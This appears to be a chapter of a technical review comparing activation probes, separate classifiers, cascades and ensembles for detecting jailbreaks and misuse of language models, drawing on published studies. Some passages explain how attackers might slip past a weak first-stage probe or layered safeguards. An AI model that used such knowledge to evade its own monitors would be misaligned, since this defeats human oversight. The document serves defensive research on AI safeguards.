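A fixed test set gives every classifier the same texts, none written to defeat the classifier being tested. A difference in scores therefore can't come from one classifier having faced more skilled attackers. The test is also easy to repeat, so researchers can change one part of a probe and measure the effect, as Anthropic did when it tested different loss functions.

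The attacks in a fixed test set reflect the system they targeted. The human attacks in Anthropic's 2025 test set came from people trying to get past separate text classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 models. These testers did not know about the probes, which ran on a different model. Their prompts may be unusually hard for text classifiers, which would bias the comparison in the probes' favor.

A fixed test set cannot show what happens when an attacker gets feedback from the probe and keeps adjusting the prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could then be weaker relative to separate classifiers, partly because they are built into the model under attack.

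Small differences between classifiers can also be due to chance. If a classifier misses 1.4% of 7,000 independent attacks, that rate is uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points either way. One tester often submits many versions of the same idea, so real attacks aren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

### Anthropic's 2025 study of prompts

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues classified only prompts, which account for most of a separate classifier's computation. They trained every classifier for one pass over about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. Claude 3.5 models generated the prompts from a written constitution. The researchers then altered them, for example by translating them, writing them in cipher or inserting them into known jailbreak templates.

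The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 came from a fixed list of dangerous biology questions, which the researchers disguised, in part with methods absent from the training data. The other 2,500 came from human testers. The researchers kept only those whose answers Anthropic's output classifier had judged harmful, so the test excludes testers' attacks that fooled that classifier.

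The harmless prompts included examples from OR-Bench, a public collection with many requests that look harmful but aren't. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues expect false positive rates on this set to be much higher than on ordinary traffic, so a 1% rate here is not comparable with a 1% rate on WildChat.

**Log-space AUROC.** The ordinary AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 10% get only a tenth of the weight, although a filter that blocks answers would be unusable at higher rates. The log-space AUROC covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and spaces them logarithmically, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

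For example, suppose classifier A detects 60% of harmful prompts at every false positive rate below 1% and 90% at every rate above it, while classifier B detects 30% and 95% in the same two ranges. An ordinary average over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% puts B ahead, with 89% against 87%. Averaging on a logarithmic scale puts A ahead, with 75% against 62.5%, which is the ranking an operator with a strict limit on false alarms would want. If a perfect classifier scores 1 on this logarithmic measure, random guessing scores about 0.02 instead of the usual 0.5.

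**The classifiers.** The researchers compared four kinds of classifier:

- Separate classifiers in five sizes, which they labelled XS, S, M, L and XL. XL is as large as the main model.
- The mean probe and the EMA probe described in the previous section.
- A suffix probe. It appends an instruction of about a hundred words to the prompt, asking whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation at the last token. The instruction encourages the model to gather the relevant information at that position.
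- Partly retrained classifiers. These share all but the last layers of the main model. The researchers trained a separate copy of those last layers to complete the same instruction with "harmful" or "not", which left the main model itself unchanged.

The table ranks them by log-space AUROC, with the extra compute each one needs as a share of the main model's.

| Rank | Classifier | Extra compute |
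|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate classifier, XL | 100% |
| 2= | Last layer retrained | 4.25%* |
| 2= | Separate classifier, L | 25% |
| 4 | Separate classifier, M | 9% |
| 5= | EMA probe | 0.1%* |
| 5= | Suffix probe | 3% |
| 7 | Separate classifier, S | 2% |
| 8 | Separate classifier, XS | 0.6% |
| 9 | Mean probe | 0.1%* |

The asterisks mark figures that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues call illustrative only. The other figures are approximations. The suffix probe needs more compute than the EMA probe because the main model has to process the added instruction. This extra compute is fixed, so its share falls as prompts get longer. The retrained layer uses the same instruction, and its 4.25% presumably includes the suffix probe's 3%.

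The EMA probe detected more misuse than a separate classifier that used 2% of the main model's compute, but less than one that used 9%. The suffix probe performed about as well as the EMA probe but needed much more compute. Retraining one layer worked much better, matching a separate classifier that used 25% of the main model's compute. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain.

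A side result helps to explain this. On data like the training data, the partly retrained classifiers had about the same loss as much smaller separate classifiers, but on the test set they did far better. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model underneath, which seems to generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. A developer who tested only on held-out training data would have underrated the partly retrained classifiers.

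The comparison may unfairly favor the methods that reuse the main model. Each of the smaller separate models was trained on an amount of data proportional to its size. A company that planned to run a small classifier on all its traffic could train it for much longer, or teach it to imitate a larger model, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this might change which approach performs better.

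### Other probes on prompts

Most academic studies measure performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flags that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

F1 is a poor measure of performance at a very low false positive rate. If half of the texts in a test are harmful, a classifier with a precision and recall of 0.88 has an F1 score of 0.88 but flags 12% of the harmless texts, whereas Anthropic's threshold in *Constitutional Classifiers++* allows 0.1%.

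Meyoyan and Del Corro asked which tokens and layers a probe should read. Their probes first summarise all the tokens within each layer and then combine the summaries of all layers into one vector. They tried three ways of summarising: taking a plain average or maximum, learning a weight for each token or layer, and using self-attention, in which the probe compares the tokens with one another. With Llama 3.2 3B as the host, they got these F1 scores on WildGuardMix, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts:

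| Method | F1 (%) | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average or maximum | 82.84 | 3,000 |
| Learned weights | 85.98 | 100,000 |
| Self-attention | 88.55 | 35 million |
| WildGuard (separate classifier) | 88.9 | 7 billion |

WildGuard was trained on the same collection, so comparing it with the self-attention probe, which it nearly tied, is a fair comparison of methods. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts with human labels for toxicity, the self-attention probe reached 84.51, compared with 82.2 for a separate 780-million-parameter classifier trained on that dataset.

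Achieving these gains takes more compute than running a linear probe. The self-attention probe adds about 1% to the compute of its 3-billion-parameter host model, by the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter. It suits a complete prompt better than an answer in progress, since self-attention relates tokens across the whole text. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 probe configurations for each dataset, which would be impractical with a classifier of several billion parameters.

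A plain linear probe can do well on some kinds of harm and poorly on others. Ermellino and colleagues fitted one to a single layer of each of several small models. They used only 500 prompts per domain, half of them unsafe, and another 100 to help choose the layer. F1 scores exceeded 0.90 in finance, regulation and law, but were around the mid-0.70s for social media and no higher for ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate speech.

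Ermellino and colleagues explain that such hate speech rarely contains explicitly hateful words, so a single direction in the activations captures it poorly. They report that their probes consistently outperformed existing guardrails. But they trained a separate probe for every domain, so their scores do not measure how one general probe would perform.

### Whole conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes situations, a broader category than misuse. They tested the probes on about 6,500 texts from six datasets, including medical dialogues, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o wrote the training texts and labelled the test texts. The researchers removed test texts that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous and balanced the rest, so the test is easier than live traffic.

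The probes read layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. The researchers compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, which they either prompted to judge the text or fine-tuned on the probes' synthetic training data.

The best probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. They beat all the models with about 1 billion parameters, the prompted Llama 3.1 8B, and both the prompted and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B. The prompted Gemma 3 27B, the prompted Llama 3.3 70B and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B beat the probes. The result against the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B is weak evidence for the probes, because that model also did worse than the smaller fine-tuned Llama, and the researchers suspect that they had not found good training settings for it. The probes have a clearer advantage in compute. By the researchers' formulas, an 8-billion-parameter classifier needs almost a million times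 as many operations as the attention probe.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes texts and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could serve as the only monitor if every false alarm affected a user. They see the probes as first filters that could run at a false positive rate of 20% to 40% and pass flagged texts on for closer analysis.

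The average also hides large differences between datasets. On Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, the probes beat every other classifier except Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers suspect that the boundary between high and low stakes is especially unclear in this dataset and that each language model draws it differently. On a mental health dataset, the probes did worse than almost every other classifier, and the researchers could not explain why.

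Training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended use improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers did not give the separate classifiers the same extra training, so this result doesn't show that probes learn more from such examples than the classifiers do.

### Anthropic's probe on whole exchanges

The comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is closer to monitoring a model as it writes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared their best linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers, a small one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one built from an internal model about a third of that size. All three scored each answer together with its prompt and could raise a flag at any point in the answer.

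The test used the roughly 7,000 exchanges from human testers described in the previous section, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. A language model judged whether an attack had obtained harmful content by checking the full answer against a list of key facts for that question, and further filters removed refusals. Each classifier again ran at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

The probe let fewer attacks through than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the one built on Haiku 4.5.

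Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This is compatible with equal refusal rates on WildChat, because WildChat covers all kinds of conversation. Suppose that 1% of conversations are about science. A classifier that refuses 5% of these and 0.05% of all others has an overall refusal rate of about 0.1%. So does one that refuses 1% of the scientific conversations and 0.09% of the others, but the first would refuse a biologist's scientific conversations five times as often. An operator with many scientific users should therefore also measure false alarms on scientific requests before choosing a threshold.

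The result is better than the 2025 result, when the EMA probe ranked between classifiers that used 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. The newer probe reads all layers and uses the smoothing and weighted loss from the previous section, which account for part of its performance. The size of the improvement is unclear because the two studies used different host models, baselines and attacks, and Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes.

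Other models probably wrote many of the test answers, since the red-teaming campaigns that the paper describes involved Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but not Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 only processed those answers so that the probe could score its activations. In real use, the probe would score text that the host model had just generated.

### Heads that score every token

Li and colleagues also note that researchers usually trained and tested earlier streaming safeguards on public datasets of answers by older models or people, so the model that the safeguard was meant to protect wrote none of the answers. Their benchmark, StreamGuardBench, uses answers written by the host models. Ten open models answered prompts from four safety datasets, which gave 268,000 prompt-answer pairs. Kimi-K2, a large language model, labelled all the pairs except those from the S-Eval dataset, whose labels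 came from an evaluation that the dataset's creators provided.

**Token labels.** These academic systems use small neural networks, called heads, instead of a weighted sum. Like Anthropic's probe, they must learn to score every token, and their developers have found several ways to train them without reliable token labels or to produce those labels.

The most direct solution is to label the tokens. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers with fine-grained annotations, and used it to train a monitor on labels for both tokens and whole answers. But such labels are expensive. *NExT-Guard* (2026) adds that they are subjective, since whether a token is harmful often depends on text far from it.

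ShieldHead corrects its labels during training. Xuan and colleagues start by giving every token the label of its whole prompt or answer, so even "the" counts as unsafe in an unsafe answer. They also keep one prototype for each class, a running average of the activations that the head most confidently assigns to that class. Each token's label then moves towards the class whose prototype its activation resembles more:

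new label = σ × old label + (1 − σ) × prototype score.

During training, σ falls from 0.98 to 0.5, so the labels change slowly at first, while the prototypes are still unreliable. If the word "the" starts with a label of 1 and its prototype score stays at 0.2, its label falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over three updates at σ = 0.5.

When Xuan and colleagues left out this correction and copied the overall label to every token, the head did slightly worse than a version trained only on the last tokens of prompts and answers. With the correction, it did better than both versions.

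Li and colleagues instead base Kelp on the assumption that an answer starts harmless and may later become harmful. They train the scores of the first ten tokens towards "harmless" and those of the last ten towards the label of the whole answer. In between, one penalty discourages any change in score from token to token, and another discourages the harm score from falling once it has risen. This training suits a system that stops at the first flag, because a reassuring last sentence cannot undo earlier harmful instructions.

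Kelp also has a memory, which it updates at every token:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate.

The candidate comes from the current activation and the old memory. The head recalculates z for each token, so strong evidence can replace most of the memory at once, while weak evidence changes it little. This update is similar to an exponential moving average, except that α is learned and changes from token to token.

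Two other recent methods avoid training a new safety classifier. *NExT-Guard* tracks features inside an existing, separate safety model that distinguish safe from unsafe samples. It provides token-level scores but still requires running the second model. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks how the host's hidden states change as it generates text. *AERIC* (2026), which also monitors the host's hidden states, gives a reason this might work even before any harmful words appear: the states can contain information about the continuation that the text so far does not reveal.

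Xuan and colleagues report that ShieldHead, with Gemma 2 9B as the host model, had an average F1 score of 79.3 on three sets of prompts, against 78.0 for the best separate classifiers. On two sets of answers, it averaged 84.3, against 84.1 for WildGuard. ShieldHead led on only one of those two sets, and on the other, BeaverTails, it scored 80.0 against WildGuard's 84.1. With Llama 3.1 8B as the host, ShieldHead's average on answers fell to 79.7, a larger difference than the gap between the two methods.

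These scores are for whole prompts and answers. To test individual tokens, Xuan and colleagues had two people label 30 prompts and answers by hand, counting every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe too. On this very small test, ShieldHead's F1 score was 84.7%. That is modestly better than the 78.6% a classifier would have scored by calling every token unsafe, since 1,745 of the 2,694 tokens were unsafe.

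**Kelp's results.** Li and colleagues calculate F1 in two ways. The response score uses only the head's verdict at the last token. The streaming score counts an answer as flagged if any token crosses the threshold, as it would if the first flag stopped the answer. These are the scores with Qwen3-8B as the host, for prompts from the datasets WildGuard and S-Eval:

| Classifier | WildGuard, response | WildGuard, streaming | S-Eval, response | S-Eval, streaming |
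|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 125 million parameters | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.894 | 0.876 |
| LlamaGuard3, 8 billion | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.250 | 0.455 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.434 | 0.635 | 0.601 | 0.655 |
| ShieldHead, 92 million | 0.585 | 0.331 | 0.853 | 0.729 |
| Kelp, 20 million | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

ShieldHead's score drops sharply when a single token can trigger a flag, while Kelp's hardly changes. Part of ShieldHead's drop may come from how Li and colleagues count flags, since an operator would smooth such a head's scores or raise its threshold before using it to stop answers. Kelp avoided the drop only when its memory and special training loss were used together. On WildGuard prompts, its streaming score was 0.51 with the memory alone and 0.41 with the loss alone.

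The paper's main result is that Kelp's average streaming F1 is 15.61% higher than the previous best. This is a difference in percentage points, and the previous best is an earlier small network that reads only the latest token's activation and was not designed for streaming. Kelp's average lead over RoBERTa on the same four datasets is only 4.1 points. RoBERTa is a small language model from 2019 that reads text and shares nothing with the host model. The much larger LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma do badly, but Li and colleagues do not report training them on the benchmark's labels, so some of their errors may reflect different definitions of harm. The test therefore does not show how Kelp compares with a modern language model fine-tuned on the same data.

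Kelp's false positive rate also appears far higher than Anthropic accepts. Without a safeguard, 16.5% of the answers to WildGuard prompts were harmful. If Kelp's precision and recall are both about 0.83, it flags roughly 3% of the harmless answers, more than thirty times the 0.1% that Anthropic allows on WildChat. WildGuard prompts are harder than ordinary conversations, so the rate on real traffic could be much lower, but Li and colleagues did not measure it.

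Kelp slowed generation only slightly, from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds for 1,024 tokens. Li and colleagues replaced each flagged answer entirely with a refusal. This reduced the share of harmful answers to WildGuard prompts from 16.5% to 3.1% when they used the verdict at the last token, and to 2.0% when any token could trigger a flag. The 2.0% does not count harmful text that a user in a live conversation would have read before the flag.

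## Combining a probe with a larger classifier

A probe that is too unreliable to block answers on its own can still be useful as the first stage of a cascade. The probe scores all traffic, and a larger external classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe escalates. The share of exchanges escalated is called the escalation rate.

In a cascade, a false alarm by the probe uses extra compute but doesn't block an answer, so the operator can set the probe's threshold much lower and catch more misuse. Suppose a probe flags 5.5% of a million harmless exchanges. Blocking every flagged exchange would mean 55,000 refusals. Sending them to a classifier that clears 99% of them would reduce that to 550. Anthropic's production system works at about these rates, escalating 5.5% of traffic and refusing 0.05%.

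Too many false alarms can still cancel most of the saving. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that look for instructions an attacker has hidden in the emails or web pages an AI agent reads. They note that having a language model check a flagged conversation takes about a second. At the default threshold of 0.5, probes trained in the usual way flagged between 41% and 80% of conversations that contained no injection, depending on the model. Adding harmless counterparts of the attacks to the training data cut this to between 4% and 27%. The test conversations closely resembled attacks, so ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer flags. But if a probe did escalate 80% of traffic, the operator would still have to run 80% of the checks it was meant to avoid.

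### What a cascade costs

The average cost of checking an exchange is

C = C₁ + f × C₂,

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ the cost of the second, and f the escalation rate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues count only harmless prompts in f, since harmful ones are so rare.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes Anthropic's first cascade, which used two classifiers and no probe. A small external classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which took about three times as much compute to run. If the second classifier's compute, C₂, is set to 1, the cascade's total is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, matching the share the paper reports.

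The later production system uses a linear probe as its first stage, so C₁ is practically zero. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than 0.433. The paper reports a roughly eightfold reduction.

| First stage | C₁ | Escalation rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 1 |
| Small external classifier | 0.333 | 10% | 0.433 |
| Small external classifier | 0.333 | 5.5% | 0.388 |
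| Probe | about 0 | 10% | 0.100 |
| Probe | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

Most of the reduction in compute comes from replacing the small external classifier in the first stage with a probe. At the same 10% escalation rate, this change alone would have cut compute by a factor of 4.3, and the lower escalation rate cuts it by a further factor of 1.8. With the small classifier as the first stage, total compute could not have fallen below 0.333, even with no escalation.

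Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report using about 40 times less compute than an older classifier that read every exchange. Updating the larger classifier and improving the software around it had already cut compute to about a third. By the formula, the probe cascade uses 18 times less compute than running the updated classifier on every exchange. Together, these reductions would be 54-fold rather than 40-fold, so the published figures are only approximate or include computation that the formula leaves out.

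Strictly, f should be a share of the computation rather than of the exchanges, because the second stage uses more computation on a long exchange than on a short one. Long answers also give the probe more chances to escalate, so the computation used may be higher than the escalation rate suggests. Escalation also adds a delay, but only to the escalated exchanges.

### One threshold or two

Anthropic's cascades use one threshold. The system treats everything below it as harmless and sends everything above it to the second stage.

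Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a prompt that scores below the lower threshold as harmless and one that scores above the upper threshold as an attack, and it sends only those in between to a Gemini model. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, for instance, it would accept a prompt that scores 0.03, flag one that scores 0.95 and send one that scores 0.4 to Gemini.

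The upper threshold saves little on ordinary traffic, because few exchanges score above it. If 0.1% do, sending those to the second stage as well adds only 0.001 to the cost, and no user is then refused on the probe's score alone. A better reason to keep the threshold is that the second stage can be wrong where the probe is right. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more of the publicly known jailbreaks than the probe did, so a cascade that always used Flash's classification would miss some that the probe had caught.

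Kramár and colleagues first tried a band of equal width on either side of the probe's normal threshold. They then chose the band's two thresholds separately, because their error measure gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. Flagging a prompt on the probe's score alone should therefore require much stronger evidence than clearing one.

McKenzie and colleagues also defer texts with middling probe scores, but they select them by rank. They sort all texts by probe score, send the k% closest to the median to a language model, and average the probe's and the model's scores for those texts. This works on their test set because half the texts are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the classes. In live traffic, nearly everything is harmless, including the median exchange, so a 10% band around the median would send the larger model thousands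 of ordinary conversations and none of the suspicious ones. An operator copying the method would have to set the band by probe score instead of rank.

Deferring the middle band does not always improve on the larger model. *CT0* (2026) describes a security model with a fast screen, which takes 8 milliseconds per request, and a slower judge. Neither is a probe on a guarded model, but the cascade has the same form. In a test on 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests, the screen escalated scores from 0.3 to 0.7:

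| System | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 264 of 300 | 13 of 210 |
| Judge alone | 289 of 300 | 30 of 210 |
| Cascade | 279 of 300 | 32 of 210 |

The cascade detected less misuse than the judge alone and raised more false alarms than either the probe or the judge alone. Its only advantage over the judge was that it used the judge for just 129 of the 510 requests. Some of the false alarms may be due to an odd setting. Outside the middle band of scores, where requests went to the judge, the cascade flagged everything above 0.2. It therefore flagged requests that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 without having the judge check them, even though the judge checked more suspicious requests.

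### How well the cascades worked

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades on prompts about biological weapons. The second stage was always their strongest classifier, which was as large as the guarded model. They tried their probes, the partly retrained model and the smaller separate models as first stages, and varied how much each one escalated. The EMA probe and the model with one retrained layer worked best, each cutting computation by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing detection.

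Whether the EMA probe or the retrained layer is better depends on the compute budget. If the whole cascade may use 5% as much compute as the strongest classifier, then by the study's illustrative figures the retrained layer uses 4.25%, leaving enough to escalate 0.75% of prompts. The EMA probe uses 0.1%, leaving enough to escalate 4.9%. At a budget of 10%, the retrained layer can escalate 5.75% of prompts, and its greater accuracy outweighs the EMA probe's ability to escalate more. The study found the same pattern, with the EMA probe ahead at budgets below 5% and the retrained layer generally ahead above that.

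Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, even though the weaker first stage contributed nothing to the final score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors. Suppose the strong classifier flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches 90% of harmful ones, while the probe escalates 10% of harmless prompts and 98% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade flags only 0.1% of harmless prompts and still catches 88.2% of harmful ones. The operator can then lower the strong classifier's threshold to catch more harmful prompts while keeping false alarms well below 1%. Real errors overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice. The cascade also treats every prompt the first stage doesn't escalate as harmless. If the first stage escalates too few, the cascade does worse than the strongest classifier alone, and at high thresholds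 it can do worse than the first stage alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a larger reduction in compute, this time for classifying prompts together with their answers. In an offline test on the stored attacks described in the previous section, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the probe on every exchange. When its score passed a threshold, they also ran the Haiku 4.5 classifier and averaged the two logits. This cascade missed fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier did when run on every exchange, and it used a hundredth of the compute.

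Under the formula, reducing computation a hundredfold requires an escalation rate of about 1%. The production system escalates 5.5%, so it uses about one-eighteenth of the computation that the same classifier would use alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a higher escalation rate makes it harder for an attacker to stay below the probe's threshold, which matters more in live use than on a fixed set of old attacks.

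The Gemini cascade classified prompts about cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that it had the lowest weighted error when it deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash about 8% of the time and otherwise used the probe's classification. This error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, and it increased when the cascade deferred more often. They also report that a cascade of this kind had a lower error than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

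Those two figures don't fit the formula if they describe the same setting, since 8% is about one-twelfth. The cheaper result may come from a setting that deferred only about 2% of prompts. Another possible explanation is that the deferred prompts were shorter than average, which would matter a lot because some test prompts had about 900,000 tokens and others fewer than 10,000.

The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the apparent lead over Flash could be due to chance. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best setting using the test results. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it still favours the cascade slightly. The cost saving is much larger than these uncertainties. Cascades with Flash as the second stage did better at every cost than cascades with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the cost estimate for Pro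 left out its reasoning tokens.

McKenzie and colleagues found smaller reductions in compute, typically two- to threefold for the same performance. A cascade that used a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 40% of texts did about as well as using that model for all of them. No cascade beat the best language model, the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, but some came close with much less compute. A fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B did worse than the probe when each was used alone, but surprisingly, combining them gave better results than the probe alone. The small model must therefore have been right about some texts that the probe got wrong.

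### Averaging a probe with an external classifier

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers into one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combine two logits, z₁ and z₂, as

z = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂,

with a weight α between 0 and 1. They tried this on the same stored attacks and at the same refusal rate as before. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, far lower than either had alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the extra-small external classifier gave only a modest improvement, even though that ensemble costs more to run.

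Averaging helps only to the extent that the two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose each logit is the correct value plus a random error with variance σ². If the correlation between the two errors is ρ, the error of the average has variance σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2. Averaging therefore reduces the variance by only 5% when ρ = 0.9, but by 25% when ρ = 0.5 and 50% when ρ = 0.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how similar the classifiers are by calculating Spearman rank correlations between the scores they gave to attacks. A value of 1 means that two classifiers put the attacks in the same order. The correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier was lower than that between the two external classifiers. The researchers conclude that the probe uses signals that the external classifiers don't, although it was trained on the same kind of data. This is plausible because only the probe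 uses the guarded model's activations.

A low rank correlation is weak evidence by itself, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with any classifier's and would only make an ensemble worse. The probe is clearly better than random, since it caught almost as many attacks as the Haiku classifier. But it also caught more than the extra-small classifier, so it would have been the better partner even with equally correlated errors. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of catching more attacks from the benefit of having less correlated errors.

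Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose α for each pair of classifiers by picking the value that let the fewest attacks through on the test set itself. Because setting α to 0 or 1 leaves only one classifier, an ensemble tuned this way can never score worse than its better member on that test set. The modest gain from the two external classifiers might therefore not carry over to new attacks. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, equal weights worked almost as well as the tuned ones, so tuning explains little of that pair's gain.

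For escalated exchanges, the production system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so with a threshold at zero the exchange would pass. If the probe gives +6 and the classifier still gives −4, the result is +1.5 and the system refuses. A high probe logit can therefore stop an attacker who has fooled the external classifier. The two logits need similar scales, because if the classifier's were ten times as large, it would determine the result in nearly every case.

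### Text that the second stage never reads

The main objection to cascades, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised themselves in 2025, is that the second stage can't correct what the first one misses. If an attacker can get the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the strong stage never checks it, so even a slightly weaker first stage could help the attacker a lot. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, lists the same problem among the limits of such systems.

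Using two different classifiers doesn't solve this, because in a simple cascade both have to flag an attack before the system refuses. The table shows what happens if each classifier misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts.

| Rule | Errors | Attacks missed | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either flags | Independent | 1% | 1.99% |
| Refuse if either flags | Identical | 10% | 1% |
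| Refuse only if both flag | Independent | 19% | 0.01% |
| Refuse only if both flag | Identical | 10% | 1% |

Independent errors thus reduce false alarms in a cascade but increase the number of missed attacks. *Agentic Security* (2026), on automated penetration testing, gives an example in which a second check with independent errors raises the share of correct flags from 14% to 57%. If the second model repeats the first one's mistakes, the share stays at 14%. *Agentic Security* warns that this tends to happen when both stages use the same model family with different prompts.

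An operator can't assume that safeguards fail independently just because they work differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for systems that refuse if any safeguard flags. If two safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, this is 1% for ρ = 0 but 5.5% for ρ = 0.5.

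Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked seven safeguards around a small open model, including two linear probes and an 8-billion-parameter guard model, and compared which of 100 harmful requests got past each. Even without any safeguard, the results of two runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that. This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the attacks used a different prompt against each safeguard, while Anthropic compared scores on identical texts. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the strength of the combined system from separate tests of its parts, they overestimated it wherever they had enough data to tell.

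One reply to the objection is to set the first threshold very low. For its first cascade, Anthropic chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. If a probe misses only 1% of attacks and the second stage misses 10% of the rest, the cascade misses 10.9%, slightly more than the 10% the second stage would miss alone. With a probe as the first stage, a low threshold adds little compute. Doubling the production system's escalation rate to 11% would raise its compute from 0.055 to 0.11, a quarter of what the earlier cascade used. However, the miss rate has to stay at 1% for attacks that people design to get past the probe, and tests on stored attacks can't show whether it does.

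An attacker also has to keep the probe's score low throughout the answer, because the production probe keeps scoring while the model writes, and a single high score sends the exchange to the second stage. With a probe that reads only prompts, like those in the 2025 study and in Google's tests, the attacker has to evade detection only once, before the answer begins.

The first stage can also look for the topic of a conversation, which is harder to hide. *Exstill* describes OpenAI's safeguard against biological misuse of GPT-5's reasoning models, in which a fast classifier first checks the topic and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the first check detects only whether the content is related to biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage already looks for jailbreaks. An attacker then has to disguise the subject as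 well as the intent. The drawback is that the reasoning model must also check every harmless conversation about biology.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested two other improvements: adding the first stage's score to the final decision, and letting the first stage refuse clear attacks by itself. Both can help when an exchange scores high, but not when the probe scores an attack as harmless. Measuring how often attackers get such a score requires testing the complete cascade. When Anthropic did this, human testers found serious vulnerabilities less often in the production system than in its predecessors.

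## Tests on data unlike the training data

An operator trains a probe and sets its threshold on a fixed collection of texts, but live traffic keeps changing. Users paste in entire code repositories, spread a request over many messages, or reach the model through a new product. Researchers call such a difference between a classifier's training data and its later inputs a distribution shift.

Kramár and colleagues designed their study of prompts about cyberattacks to test how probes handle unfamiliar requests. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and left several kinds of prompt out of the training data. The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how probes handle unfamiliar answers.

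### The Gemini test sets

The training set was small. It had 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that become malicious over several messages. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks. The researchers then tested the probes on nine sets, some of which had no counterpart in training or in validation (the data used for tuning):

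| Test set | Similar texts in training | Similar texts in validation |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | yes | yes |
| Short harmless security prompts | yes | no |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | yes | no |
| Long ordinary prompts | no | no |
| Short attacks | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no |
| Long attacks | no | no |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | no | no |

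The harmless security texts are hard negatives, meaning they closely resemble attacks. One is a question about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The next section covers the results on the last two sets.

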